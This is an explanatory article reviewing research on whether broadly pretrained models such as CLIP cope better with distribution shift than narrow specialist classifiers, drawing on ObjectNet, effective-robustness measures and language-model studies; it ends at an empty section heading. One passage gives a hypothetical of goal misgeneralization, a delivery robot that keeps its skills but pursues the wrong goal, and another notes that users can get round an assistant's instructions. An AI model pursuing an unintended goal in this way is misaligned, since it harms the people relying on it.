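# Does Broad Pretraining Make AI Models Less Brittle Than Narrow Specialists?

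## What makes a model brittle, and what makes it narrow?

A brittle model tends to work well on data like its training data and fail when the data change. For most of the 2010s, developers trained a separate model for each job on examples collected for that job, and people often complained that these models were brittle. More recently, developers have tended to train one large model on very varied data and adapt it to many jobs. These broad models often hold up better when conditions change. This is relevant to the long-standing preference of some people who work on AI safety for narrow systems, which do one thing and can do little else.

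A test with household objects shows what brittleness looks like. Throughout the 2010s, researchers trained and ranked image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from Flickr and similar sites. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) instead paid 5,982 online workers to photograph things they had at home, such as chairs, teapots and T-shirts. An app randomly chose which of four rooms each worker should use, how to turn the object and which of three angles to photograph it from. The team kept 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which also appear in ImageNet.

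On those 113 kinds, six leading classifiers released between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's own test photographs. One of them, ResNet-152, gave the right label 29% of the time. Its accuracy was 60 to 80% on plungers, safety pins and drills, and under 5% on French presses, pitchers and plates. Seven human annotators reached about 95% in a preliminary check, though they only had to say which objects were in the scene. MIT News, in *This object-recognition dataset stumped the world's best computer vision models*, reported a drop from a high of 97% to 50–55%. Those figures apparently count an answer as correct if the right label is among a model's first five guesses.

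Much of the loss came from how the objects were photographed. Between the best and worst settings for each kind of object, accuracy varied by about 15 points with the background, 20 with the rotation and 15 with the viewpoint. When Barbu and colleagues counted only the favourable settings, accuracy recovered most of the way to the ImageNet level. The classifiers had evidently learned more about how people usually photograph plates than about what plates look like in general.

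Borji (2021) considered the comparison partly unfair in *Contemplating real-world object classification*. ImageNet pictures tend to show one object close up, while ObjectNet pictures often contain several, so a model might name an object other than the target. He drew boxes around the target objects in 18,574 images and gave the models only the contents of each box. Accuracy rose by about 10 to 15 points over the published figures, and in his own runs accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. He also found many images that people struggle with. A large gap remained, and he concluded that the models "still suffer drastically".

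Image models improved after researchers and developers adopted ObjectNet, according to a later MIT News article, *Image recognition accuracy*. But new specialist models still show the old pattern. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) trained detectors of machine-written text on nine of the ten subject domains in the MAGE benchmark and tested them on the tenth, holding out each domain in turn. In all ten rounds, the standard detector scored well below its level on familiar domains. Training on several benchmarks at once helped, but scores on a benchmark left out of training stayed far below the detectors' usual level.

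### Training, testing and shift

A model learns from training data, and its developers score it on test data, which they hold back from training. Both usually come from the same source, so an ordinary test score measures how well the model handles data like its training data. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on. Data like the training data are called in-distribution, and data unlike them out-of-distribution.

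The effect of a shift can be written as a simple sum:

error in use = error on data like the training data + extra error from the shift

An ordinary test set estimates the first term on the right but gives no information about the second. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats the second term as a separate problem that standard theory does not cover. Its examples are a medical model used at a new hospital, a vision system used with a new camera in a new climate, and a language model used under new laws and with new styles of prompt. It also notes that no model can be expected to generalize to arbitrary conditions, because the conditions it meets must have some relation to those it trained in.

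Which learned relations still hold depends on what changed. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes in the inputs, in the mix of correct answers, and in the correct answer to a given input. ObjectNet mostly changed the inputs, since a plate on a bed is still a plate. A disease that becomes more common changes the mix of correct answers. Yang and colleagues illustrate the third kind of change with a model trained before 2023 that is asked which team Messi plays for and may rank Paris Saint-Germain above Inter Miami. A larger and more varied collection of photographs may well include plates on beds, but no data collected before Messi moved can include the move.

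Researchers also separate natural distribution shift from synthetic shift. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) defines a shift as natural if the test uses only unmodified images, as ObjectNet does, and synthetic if someone alters existing images, for example by adding noise, blur or simulated snow. Synthetic shifts are precise and easy to produce, but natural shifts, though harder to define, are closer to what a deployed system will encounter.

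Broad pretraining means training a model on large, varied data before anyone has chosen a particular task for it. This produces a general model, also called a foundation model. A specialist learns one task from data collected for that task. Domain foundation models fall between the two because they are pretrained broadly, but only within a single field such as radiology or weather.

People commonly use a general model either zero-shot or after fine-tuning. Zero-shot use means giving the model no training examples from the task. CLIP is an image model that OpenAI trained on pictures and the text found with them on the internet. To sort dogs from cats with CLIP zero-shot, for example, a user supplies the phrases "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and takes whichever fits each picture better. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained model on examples from the task.

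Broadly pretrained models can still do surprisingly badly on some tasks. In its announcement of CLIP, OpenAI reported that the model scored 88% on a standard set of handwritten digits, where people score 99.75%. OpenAI attributed this to the model generalizing poorly to images its pretraining data did not cover.

It is also harder to say what counts as new for a general model. An ImageNet classifier's thousand training categories are easy to list, but when a language model has trained on a large part of the web, nobody can easily tell whether a given question falls outside its training data. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) notes that out-of-distribution data is less clearly defined for language than elsewhere in machine learning, partly because a natural distribution of language is hard to specify. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026)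 adds that huge, mixed training sets make it harder to see where a model's competence ends.

According to *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026), distribution shift remains a challenge even for modern language models, partly because of variables that the text does not reveal. For instance, two patients might type the same question but differ in some way that changes the right answer.

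### Four kinds of brittleness

ObjectNet measures one kind of brittleness, the unintended loss of accuracy under natural shift. This loss often comes from a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. In a well-known example that Borji repeats, a model trained only on camels on sand and cows on grass does well in training but has trouble recognizing a cow on sand.

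Failure against an adversary is different because someone is deliberately searching for an input that breaks the model. That input can look ordinary. Some of the attacks that Taori and colleagues tested changed each pixel value by no more than two steps on a 255-step scale. Average accuracy is a fair summary of how a model copes with new hospitals or cameras, but it is a poor measure of how the model copes with an attacker, who can use an input that occurs once in a billion ordinary cases every time if they can find it.

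Confabulation, often called hallucination, is a confident false statement that a model makes when it lacks the knowledge to answer. A model can instead abstain by declining to answer or passing the case to a person or another system. An accuracy score does not distinguish confabulation from abstention. Two models might each get 80% of questions right, but if one flags the 20% it gets wrong as doubtful and the other answers everything with equal confidence, only the first is safe to leave unattended.

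Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Suppose a delivery robot is trained in a town where every parcel goes to a green door. In another town, it might drive well but leave every parcel at a green door, whatever the address. Better driving would let it misdeliver more parcels, so robust skills can make this failure worse.

A model can be strong on one of these and weak on another. The best evidence in the older literature comes from Taori and colleagues, who tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They compared how well models resisted synthetic changes with their effective robustness, which is the accuracy a model keeps under shift beyond what its ordinary test score predicts. On a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, the correlation was 0.24 for noise, blur and similar damage, and −0.05 for adversarial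 attacks. On ObjectNet, it was about zero for image damage and negative for attacks. On two sets of video frames, the correlation with image damage was higher, at 0.61 and 0.52. Synthetic tests are therefore of some use, but they are a poor substitute for natural ones.

Some models in that study were trained to withstand attacks. Their answers were steadier across neighbouring video frames than their ordinary accuracy predicted, but those built on ResNet-50, a common architecture, were on average less accurate on the hard frames than a ResNet-50 without this training. CLIP is also robust to some changes and not others. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found it weak under both synthetic shifts and adversarial attacks, and suggested that its good record on natural shifts might be partly due to overlap between its training data and the tests.

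These measurements cover only natural shift, synthetic damage and attacks in image classifiers. By definition, confabulation and goal misgeneralization can also vary separately from accuracy, as the examples of the two 80% models and the robot show. Finding out how much this happens in real systems requires separate measurements.

### Three senses of "narrow"

The word "narrow" has at least three meanings. It can mean that a model was trained on narrow data, that people use it for only one task, or that it can do only one task. People often confuse these meanings when they argue about narrow AI.

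| System | Data it learned from | What people use it for | What it can do without further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier | One collection of labelled photographs | Labelling photographs | Assign its 1,000 categories |
| Language model that a bank instructs to answer only account questions | Very broad | One task | A great many things |
| Pretrained image model fine-tuned to output only "tumour" or "no tumour" | Broad, then one task | One task | One task |
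| Domain foundation model for radiology | One field | Several tasks in that field | Several tasks in that field |

The ImageNet classifier is narrow in its training data, its abilities and its use. OpenAI writes that such a model predicts its categories well and "that's all it can do". The bank's assistant is narrow only in use. Its instructions limit what it is supposed to do, but a customer who gets round them can still use its other abilities. The tumour model was trained on broad data but can do only one task, while the radiology model has several abilities despite being trained on data from one field.

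Ability needs the qualification in the table's last column because further training can nearly always add to what a model can do. According to OpenAI, moving an ImageNet model to a new task takes a new dataset, a new output layer and some fine-tuning. This is a modest barrier for a skilled engineer but a real one for a system running unattended. The tumour model's abilities are also hard to judge, because it can output only two words but may still retain much of what it learned in pretraining.

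The safety argument for narrow systems is mainly about their limited abilities. A system that can only label X-rays cannot write malicious code or send persuasive emails, and people can check the one thing it does. The robustness findings mainly concern how a model behaves after learning from a wide or a restricted range of examples. Evidence that broadly trained models are less brittle therefore doesn't show, without further argument, that capable, many-purpose systems are safer.

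The empirical question is whether general models are less brittle than specialists, and on which of the four kinds of brittleness. The design question is whether, if they are, builders whose first concern is safety should prefer them. A yes to the first question would not settle the second, partly because a mistake by a system with many abilities can do more damage than a mislabelled pitcher. The tumour model also suggests that builders may be able to train a model on broad data without giving it broad abilities.

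## How much better do general models cope when real-world data change?

General models and specialists are hard to compare when data change because they usually differ in ordinary accuracy too. A model that does better on familiar data tends to do better on unfamiliar data, and that alone doesn't make it less brittle. The 2021 results for CLIP, the best-known evidence that general models are more robust, use a measure that separates robustness from accuracy.

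### Separating robustness from accuracy

Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary models. The first scores 80% on the standard test and 75% under shift, while the second scores 90% and 76%. Ranking them by accuracy under shift would favor the second, although it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5. Ranking by the size of the drop isn't reliable either, because the normal drop depends on a model's accuracy on the standard test.

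Their solution was to work out what accuracy under shift is normal for a model with a given ordinary score, and to count only what a model achieves beyond that. They define effective robustness, ρ, as:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here f is the model, acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard test, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test. β gives the shifted-test accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy tend to reach. A model with ρ = 0 does about as well on the shifted test as its standard accuracy would suggest.

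Taori and colleagues estimated β from 78 standard models, which were trained only on the usual ImageNet training set, with no special technique for robustness. They plotted each model's standard accuracy against its accuracy under shift, after applying a logit transformation to both. This transformation replaces an accuracy p with ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, is a much bigger step than going from 50% to 51%. On this scale the models lie close to a straight line, and β is that line converted back to ordinary percentages.

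Suppose, for example, that the fitted line had a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1. (These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) For a model that scores 76% on the standard test:

1. The logit of 0.76 is ln(0.76 / 0.24), or about 1.153.
2. Multiplying by the slope and adding the intercept gives 0.153.
3. Converting 0.153 back to a percentage gives 53.8%.

If the model scores 70% under shift, its effective robustness is 70 − 53.8 = 16.2 points. A second model that scores 88% on the standard test and 73% under shift is more accurate on both tests, but its effective robustness is zero because the line predicts 73% for it.

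A hospital or factory choosing between these two models should probably take the second one, since it makes fewer mistakes in the new conditions. Effective robustness instead measures whether something about how a model was built helps it cope with change beyond making it more accurate in general. A technique can even raise effective robustness by making a model less accurate. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift that a technique produces. For example, the attack-resistant models described earlier had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames, but the ResNet-50 versions had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

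### What more data achieved by 2020

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models on seven natural shifts. Standard accuracy closely predicted accuracy under shift. Among standard models, it explained essentially all the variation on ImageNetV2, a new test set built by closely following ImageNet's original process, 95% on ObjectNet and one set of video frames, and 83% on another set of frames. Years of better network designs had made models more accurate, but not much more robust than their accuracy predicted.

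Most of the exceptions among the accurate models had trained on far more data than the usual ImageNet set, and their gains on ImageNetV2 were small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of 1,000 did best, with 2.1 points of effective robustness. A group of models trained on a billion Instagram images gained about 1.5 points. The most accurate model in the study, an EfficientNet that also learned from 300 million images belonging to Google, gained 1.1 points, reducing its accuracy drop from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another model trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

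Extra data helped much more on some other shifts. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, the best model trained on extra data had 29.1 points of effective robustness. But Taori and colleagues warn that these models may have seen many such renditions in training, and several other models with large training sets gained little or nothing.

Taori and colleagues also trained models on less data, using between a half and a thirty-second of the ImageNet training images, or only 500, 250 or 125 of its categories. The models became less accurate, but their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 didn't change. So the number of images doesn't seem to matter much, at least at this scale. They acknowledge that extra data may start to help only once a model is close to its best possible ordinary accuracy, and their experiments with smaller sets would not show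 this.

Results for individual models are consistent with the weak correlation between artificial and natural robustness described earlier. A model trained on images with altered colour saturation lost only 1 point of accuracy when the saturation of test images changed, while an ordinary model lost 12. On neighbouring video frames, however, the first model lost 18 points and the ordinary model lost 19. DeepAugment, which distorts training images in more elaborate ways, gave up to 11.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R when combined with a second such method, but DeepAugment gave none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

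The link between accuracy on altered images and robustness to real-world change can look stronger than it is when researchers don't control for ordinary accuracy. Gu and colleagues reported correlations near 0.95 between robustness on video and accuracy on images with altered colours, while Taori and colleagues later found correlations of about 0.1 to 0.5. Part of the difference is probably that accurate models do better on both tests, though the two groups also prepared their video data differently.

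### How widely the line holds

Effective robustness is only meaningful if ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under shift. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that it does for a wide range of tasks. The relationship held on variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories), and for estimating the pose of household objects in synthetic images, classifying satellite photographs, and identifying animals in wildlife images. It also held across different architectures, training settings, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

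The correlation was weaker for some of the artificial changes made to CIFAR-10 images and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images. This is a concern for medical uses, because a good score on familiar tissue images may be less useful for predicting how a model will do on unfamiliar ones. Miller and colleagues suggest a possible explanation based on a simple mathematical model of the data, in which the strength of the correlation depends on how the shift changes the way the input features vary together. If this is right, a developer can't assume in advance that a new shift will preserve the usual relationship.

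Accuracy on changed data does not always rise steadily with accuracy on the original test. ImageNet-A contains only web photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. In Taori and colleagues' tests, models less accurate than a ResNet-50 did barely better than chance on this set. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet brought at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. A test built around one model's mistakes can therefore be very hard for weaker models but become easy for slightly better ones, which is a reason to interpret fast progress on it cautiously.

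### CLIP's results in 2021

Almost all the models in these studies had trained on ImageNet at some point, even those that had also trained on a billion other pictures. So it was unclear whether the brittleness came from deep learning in general or from ImageNet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) used CLIP to investigate this.

CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. To cover many subjects, its developers searched for pairs whose text matched one of 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs for each query. They trained CLIP to match each image with its text in batches of 32,768 pairs.

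The largest CLIP model, used zero-shot, scored 76.2% on ImageNet, about the same as a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. CLIP did better under shift, although the usual line predicts that models with equal ordinary accuracy will do equally well. Across seven natural shifts, the ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes as on ImageNet photographs of the same categories. All the zero-shot CLIP models had much higher effective robustness than ImageNet models, and they cut the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%.

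CLIP scored 72.3% on ObjectNet, while ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-101, scored 29% in the original ObjectNet study. The two tests were probably not run in exactly the same way, but that is unlikely to explain most of the 43-point difference.

Radford and colleagues also compared CLIP with two of the strongest ImageNet models of the time. Both were far more accurate than CLIP on ImageNet, and both had learned from hundreds of millions of other images as well as ImageNet.

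| Test (accuracy in %) | Zero-shot CLIP | EfficientNet-L2 | FixResNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 88.3 | 86.4 |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs, same collection process) | 70.1 | 80.2 | 78.0 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs a ResNet-50 got wrong) | 77.2 | 84.9 | 68.4 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and the like) | 88.9 | 74.7 | 80.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (sketches) | 60.2 | 47.6 | 59.1 |
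| ObjectNet (household objects) | 72.3 | 68.5 | 57.8 |
| ImageNet-Vid, selected video frames | 95.3 | 88.0 | 85.8 |
| ImageNet-Vid, worst nearby frame | 89.2 | 82.1 | 72.2 |
| YouTube-BB, selected video frames | 95.2 | 67.7 | 68.9 |
| YouTube-BB, worst nearby frame | 88.5 | 63.5 | 57.7 |

The tests cover different sets of categories, so the table is best read along each row. CLIP was about 12 points behind the EfficientNet on ImageNet, but beat both other models on five of the seven shifts. It lost to both on ImageNetV2, the shift most like ImageNet. Its accuracy fell 6 points there and the EfficientNet's fell 8, so CLIP's greater robustness to this mild shift did not make up for its lower starting accuracy. On ImageNet-A, CLIP scored between the other two.

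Some of CLIP's advantage on the video tests comes from its flexible labels. These tests use broader categories than ImageNet, such as "person". ImageNet has no general category for people, so the testers counted an ImageNet model's predictions of "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver" as "person". CLIP could use the word "person" directly. Using each test's own category names raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly because of large improvements on a few tests. This flexibility is a benefit of a general model, but it isn't the same as recognizing objects better in unfamiliar conditions.

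OpenAI ran these tests on its own model, although other researchers built the test sets. Researchers disagree about whether CLIP's large gains came from learning better concepts or from seeing more kinds of pictures, and about whether effective robustness is a fair measure for such a model. Radford and colleagues also found that most of the advantage disappeared once they fitted CLIP to ImageNet's labels.

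### Image classifiers in 2025

More recent work suggests that the answer depends heavily on which shift one measures. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 classifiers on pictures made by an image generator. The pictures showed 100 ImageNet categories under 14 changes, including snow, fog, cartoon style and tattoo style, at five levels of severity. Because they are generated, they don't count as natural shift in Taori and colleagues' sense, but generating them makes it possible to increase one change gradually, which is very hard to do with real photographs. The pictures also seem fairly realistic. In a user study, only about 1% of them failed to show the intended object, and training a ResNet-50 on them raised its score on ImageNet-R by more than 10%.

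The models' rankings changed with the type and severity of the shift. A standard vision transformer, a common type of image model, did better than its rivals when the pictures looked slightly like paintings but worse when the resemblance was strong. Failures rose gradually as snow increased, while many models failed suddenly at about the same level of cartoon style. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that at this point the models may have started to label the pictures "comic book", one of ImageNet's categories.

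Each model's score is its loss of accuracy under shift divided by that of AlexNet, an early classifier, so lower is better. A vision transformer trained only on the usual ImageNet set scored 0.926. Training it first on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories lowered this to 0.722, which supports the view that broader data helps. But the same kind of model scored 0.636 when it first learned from the usual ImageNet pictures without their labels, using a method called DINO, and then trained on the labels. Two other label-free methods gave 0.669 and 0.732, so two of the three did better than the larger dataset. A newer training recipe, with labels and no extra data, gave 0.610.

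In this benchmark, changing how a model learned often helped more than giving it more varied data. But the models are all ImageNet classifiers, and the larger ImageNet is much less varied than the web data used to train CLIP. Unlike effective robustness, the benchmark's score also doesn't fully separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. The results are evidence that broad data isn't the only source of robustness, but they don't overturn CLIP's results.

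### Language models

Language models are harder to assess because they lack the standard test that measuring effective robustness requires. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the shifts that matter for them include new dialects and software tools, much longer texts, and changes in who or what grades the answers. The paper also notes that a language model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, yet fail when users want something different or interact with it in a new way.

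The early evidence was mixed. According to Radford and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) found that pretraining improved relative robustness in sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative), meaning that pretrained models were more accurate when the data shifted. But Miller and colleagues (2020) found little evidence of effective robustness in question answering, as the models they tested handled shifts about as well as their ordinary accuracy predicted. Both studies were done before zero-shot use became common, and Radford and colleagues wondered whether zero-shot language models would show the same gains as CLIP.

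Later studies confirm that language models still perform worse when data shift. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) cites 2023 experiments in which performance frequently fell by 20% on shifted versions of GLUE, a standard set of language tasks. It also cites Wu and colleagues (2025), who found that reading comprehension could fall by up to 70% as the passages changed naturally over time. According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), large language models have some resilience to mild shifts because their training data are extensive, but can degrade abruptly under severe ones, such as a different language or highly specialized jargon. CLIP's poor performance on handwritten digits is consistent with this.

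A good result on one shifted test is also a poor guide to the next. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of open language models, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each model trained on up to 128 examples from one dataset and was tested on seven others, and every model did badly on at least one of the seven. After fine-tuning on SNLI, the largest OPT model scored 96.1% on SNLI and 86.0% on MNLI, a similar dataset, but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing would give 50%. The largest OLMo2 model did better on PAWS, at 69.6%, but worse on SciTail, a dataset drawn from science questions, where it scored 60.7% and the OPT model scored 76.8%.

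Boglioni and colleagues controlled for ordinary accuracy with a method much like effective robustness. At many points during fine-tuning, they predicted each model's score on every shifted test from its score on the original task, and recorded how far the real score was above or below the prediction. They found no consistent pattern in whether a model that did better than predicted on one test also did so on the others. Results on two tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and larger models were no more consistent.

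This is a reason to doubt any claim that a language model is robust in general. But the study covered only one task and models with at most 32 billion parameters, and researchers designed some of its tests to expose shortcuts rather than to reflect natural shifts. Boglioni and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the tests during pretraining.

The largest of these studies on real users is *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. It uses WildChat, a million prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for free access. The researchers divided the English prompts by date, by type of user (how early people started and how much they used the service) and by location, such as California or Tokyo. This gave 192 combinations in which a model trained on one group of prompts would be used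 on another.

For each combination, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same pretrained model, one on the first group and the other, the "oracle", on prompts like those in the test. Both copies answered the same 100 new prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which answer was better. For example, a model trained on the first few months of data lost 53% of its comparisons on prompts from four months later and tied 15%. On average, models trained on a different group from the test lost 73% of comparisons, and they lost 88% when the groups differed by type of user.

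A 73% loss rate means that the judge preferred the other model's answer 73% of the time, not that accuracy fell by 73%. Small but consistent differences in quality or style could produce a high loss rate, so the figures show that shift matters but not how much worse the answers were. GPT-4o was the only judge, and the models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026.

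Part of the difficulty comes from variables that are missing from the text. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* argues that the usual corrections for shift ignore these variables. Its method estimates a model's worst-case performance, given an assumption about how strong their influence is. Using these estimates to choose and train models led to better actual performance under shift than the standard corrections did, which suggests that at least some of the loss is avoidable.

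In the prompt study, both models in each comparison started from the same broad pretraining and differed only in the prompts they were fine-tuned on. The headline figure is therefore weaker evidence about general models and specialists than it seems. Even with broad pretraining, models did worse when fine-tuned on the wrong users' prompts. To find out whether pretraining reduced that drop, researchers would also need to train a model from scratch on the same prompts and compare how much its performance fell.

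## Does the robustness come from better understanding or from wider coverage?

CLIP loses less accuracy than ImageNet models when pictures change. One explanation is that CLIP understands objects better, so it can recognize a chair in conditions absent from its training data. The other is that its training data already covered most of the conditions in the tests. Only better understanding should help in situations unlike those in the training data.

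OpenAI keeps CLIP's 400 million training pairs private, so outside researchers can't directly check what the data covers. Most have instead trained their own CLIP-style models on data they could control.

### Five possible causes

CLIP differs from earlier image classifiers in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of its robustness:

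1. the size of the training set
2. the training distribution, meaning what kinds of images the set contains
3. learning from text instead of category labels
4. using text phrases to name the categories at test time
5. the contrastive loss, which is CLIP's objective of matching images with their own texts

Taori and colleagues' experiments with smaller training sets had already counted against size, so Fang and colleagues concentrated on the other four.

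To test the effect of text, Fang and colleagues needed one set of images with both captions and labels. Many of ImageNet's labelled photographs came from Flickr, where users had written about them. The team took the 14.2 million web addresses in an older ImageNet release, kept the Flickr photographs in the 1,000 standard categories, and retrieved each picture's title, description and tags. After cleaning, the resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, had 463,622 images. The text included the category name for 94% of them.

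They then trained a CLIP model on the images and captions, and an ordinary classifier with the same image network on the images and labels. On most natural shifts the two kinds of model followed roughly the same line, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from the language half of OpenAI's model made the new CLIP more accurate but no more robust than its accuracy predicted.

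Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping varied web images but removing nearly all the language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million captioned Flickr images that gives CLIP extra robustness when it is trained on them. They first trained a model on the images alone by having it match altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet category names, which gave labels for about 1.7 million images, and trained the model on those labels. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. The two models had similar effective robustness.

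The other two possible causes also explained little of the robustness. In over a hundred experiments with different phrases and category names, some phrasings raised effective robustness, but only by lowering ordinary accuracy, as mixing in random guesses also does. Three other contrastive methods, trained on ImageNet, produced little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training distribution. Their evidence that captions add little robustness is fairly strong because the main comparison used identical images. But the best model trained on natural captions alone got only 31.5% on ImageNet, against 76.2% for OpenAI's largest CLIP model, so captions could still matter more at a larger scale. The experiments also don't identify which property of the web images made CLIP robust.

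### Mixing data sources

If variety itself makes models robust, combining several sources should help. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, tested this with six collections of 5 to 15 million image-text pairs each. The pairs came from Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia, the stock-photo company Shutterstock and two broad web crawls.

No source of training images was best on every shift. Models trained on Shutterstock images did best on ImageNet-Sketch, and models trained on Reddit images had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. All six sources gave the same trend on ImageNetV2. Models trained on Wikipedia's carefully curated images weren't necessarily more robust than models trained on barely filtered ones.

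Nguyen and colleagues then mixed 7.5 million pairs from Flickr with 7.5 million from LAION, a large public collection of web images. The resulting models had effective robustness between that of models trained on Flickr alone and that of models trained on LAION alone. The same was true when they used all 30 million pairs, and changing the proportions moved robustness smoothly from one source's level to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two separately trained models gave about the same robustness as training one model on an equal mixture.

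This result counts somewhat against the idea that breadth produces a general ability to cope with change, because a model with that ability should have benefited from training on both sources. It fits the coverage explanation better. Training on a collection with many drawings probably helps a model with drawings, and adding other pictures makes drawings a smaller share of the training data.

A larger mixed dataset can still make a model more accurate overall. But a developer who wants a model to handle a particular kind of change may do better by adding data relevant to that change than by adding data of every kind.

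### The choice of ordinary test

Fang and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both used ImageNet accuracy to predict how well a model should do under distribution shift. This is reasonable for models trained on ImageNet but questionable for models trained on other data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that the choice of accuracy measure used for the prediction can determine which models look robust.

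An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose model A trained on ImageNet and model B on Flickr images. A scores 70% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 50% on ordinary Flickr ones, while B scores 50% on ImageNet and 70% on Flickr. Both score 60% on a third, shifted test. Suppose also that a typical model does as well on the shifted test as on the ordinary one. Then:

- If ImageNet is the ordinary test, B did 10 points better than predicted and A did 10 points worse.
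- If Flickr is the ordinary test, A did 10 points better than predicted and B did 10 points worse.
- If the prediction uses the average of both tests, it is 60% for each model, and neither has any effective robustness.

A model tends to do worse on an ordinary test that doesn't match its training data, which lowers the score expected of it under shift and makes its actual score look impressive. Shi and colleagues found this effect when they compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC-15M, the Flickr set, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The Flickr models looked more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when the ordinary test was a held-out set of Flickr images.

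Their solution is to predict accuracy under shift from both ordinary tests. Using the same logit transformation as Taori and colleagues, they fit:

logit(predicted accuracy under shift) = w₁ · logit(acc₁) + w₂ · logit(acc₂) + b

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are a model's scores on the two ordinary tests, and w₁, w₂ and b are numbers fitted to many models. Fitting them requires models with many different pairs of scores, so Shi and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of the two datasets. Effective robustness is again the actual accuracy minus the predicted accuracy.

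They used this method to compare models trained on ImageNet, on 15 million LAION pairs, and on mixtures of the two. The table gives the average effective robustness, in percentage points, of the 14 models trained only on LAION.

| Shifted test | Predicted from ImageNet accuracy only | Predicted from ImageNet and LAION accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.48 | −0.65 |
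| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 4.24 | 1.77 |
| Average | 5.96 | 0.00 |

Predictions also became much more accurate. ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation between models on ImageNet-R and 28% on ImageNet-Sketch. Both scores together explained 98% and 94%.

Some of this improvement is unsurprising, because two scores always fit a given group of models at least as well as one, and the LAION models were in the group used for fitting. As a better check, Shi and colleagues tried the formula on models outside that group, from OpenCLIP, an independent reproduction of CLIP trained on LAION. The average effective robustness of these models fell from 22.59 points to 1.30, but on ImageNet-R they still had 7.49 points. So the adjustment removes most of the apparent gain, but perhaps not all of it.

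Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing what every model trained on, which excludes models with private training data. It also assumes that the two ordinary tests are more like each other than like the shifted one, and that the usual relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy holds. They note that a shifted test may no longer be a shift for a model trained on much of the web. They left other kinds of data, such as language, to future work.

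Shi and colleagues' result is compatible with Fang and colleagues' finding that CLIP's advantage comes from its training data. LAION contains many drawings as well as photographs, so a good score on held-out LAION images probably already reflects some skill with drawings. Shi and colleagues' adjustment counts that skill as ordinary accuracy instead of extra robustness. Someone who needs to label sketches would still be better off with the model trained on LAION.

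### Removing images that resemble the tests

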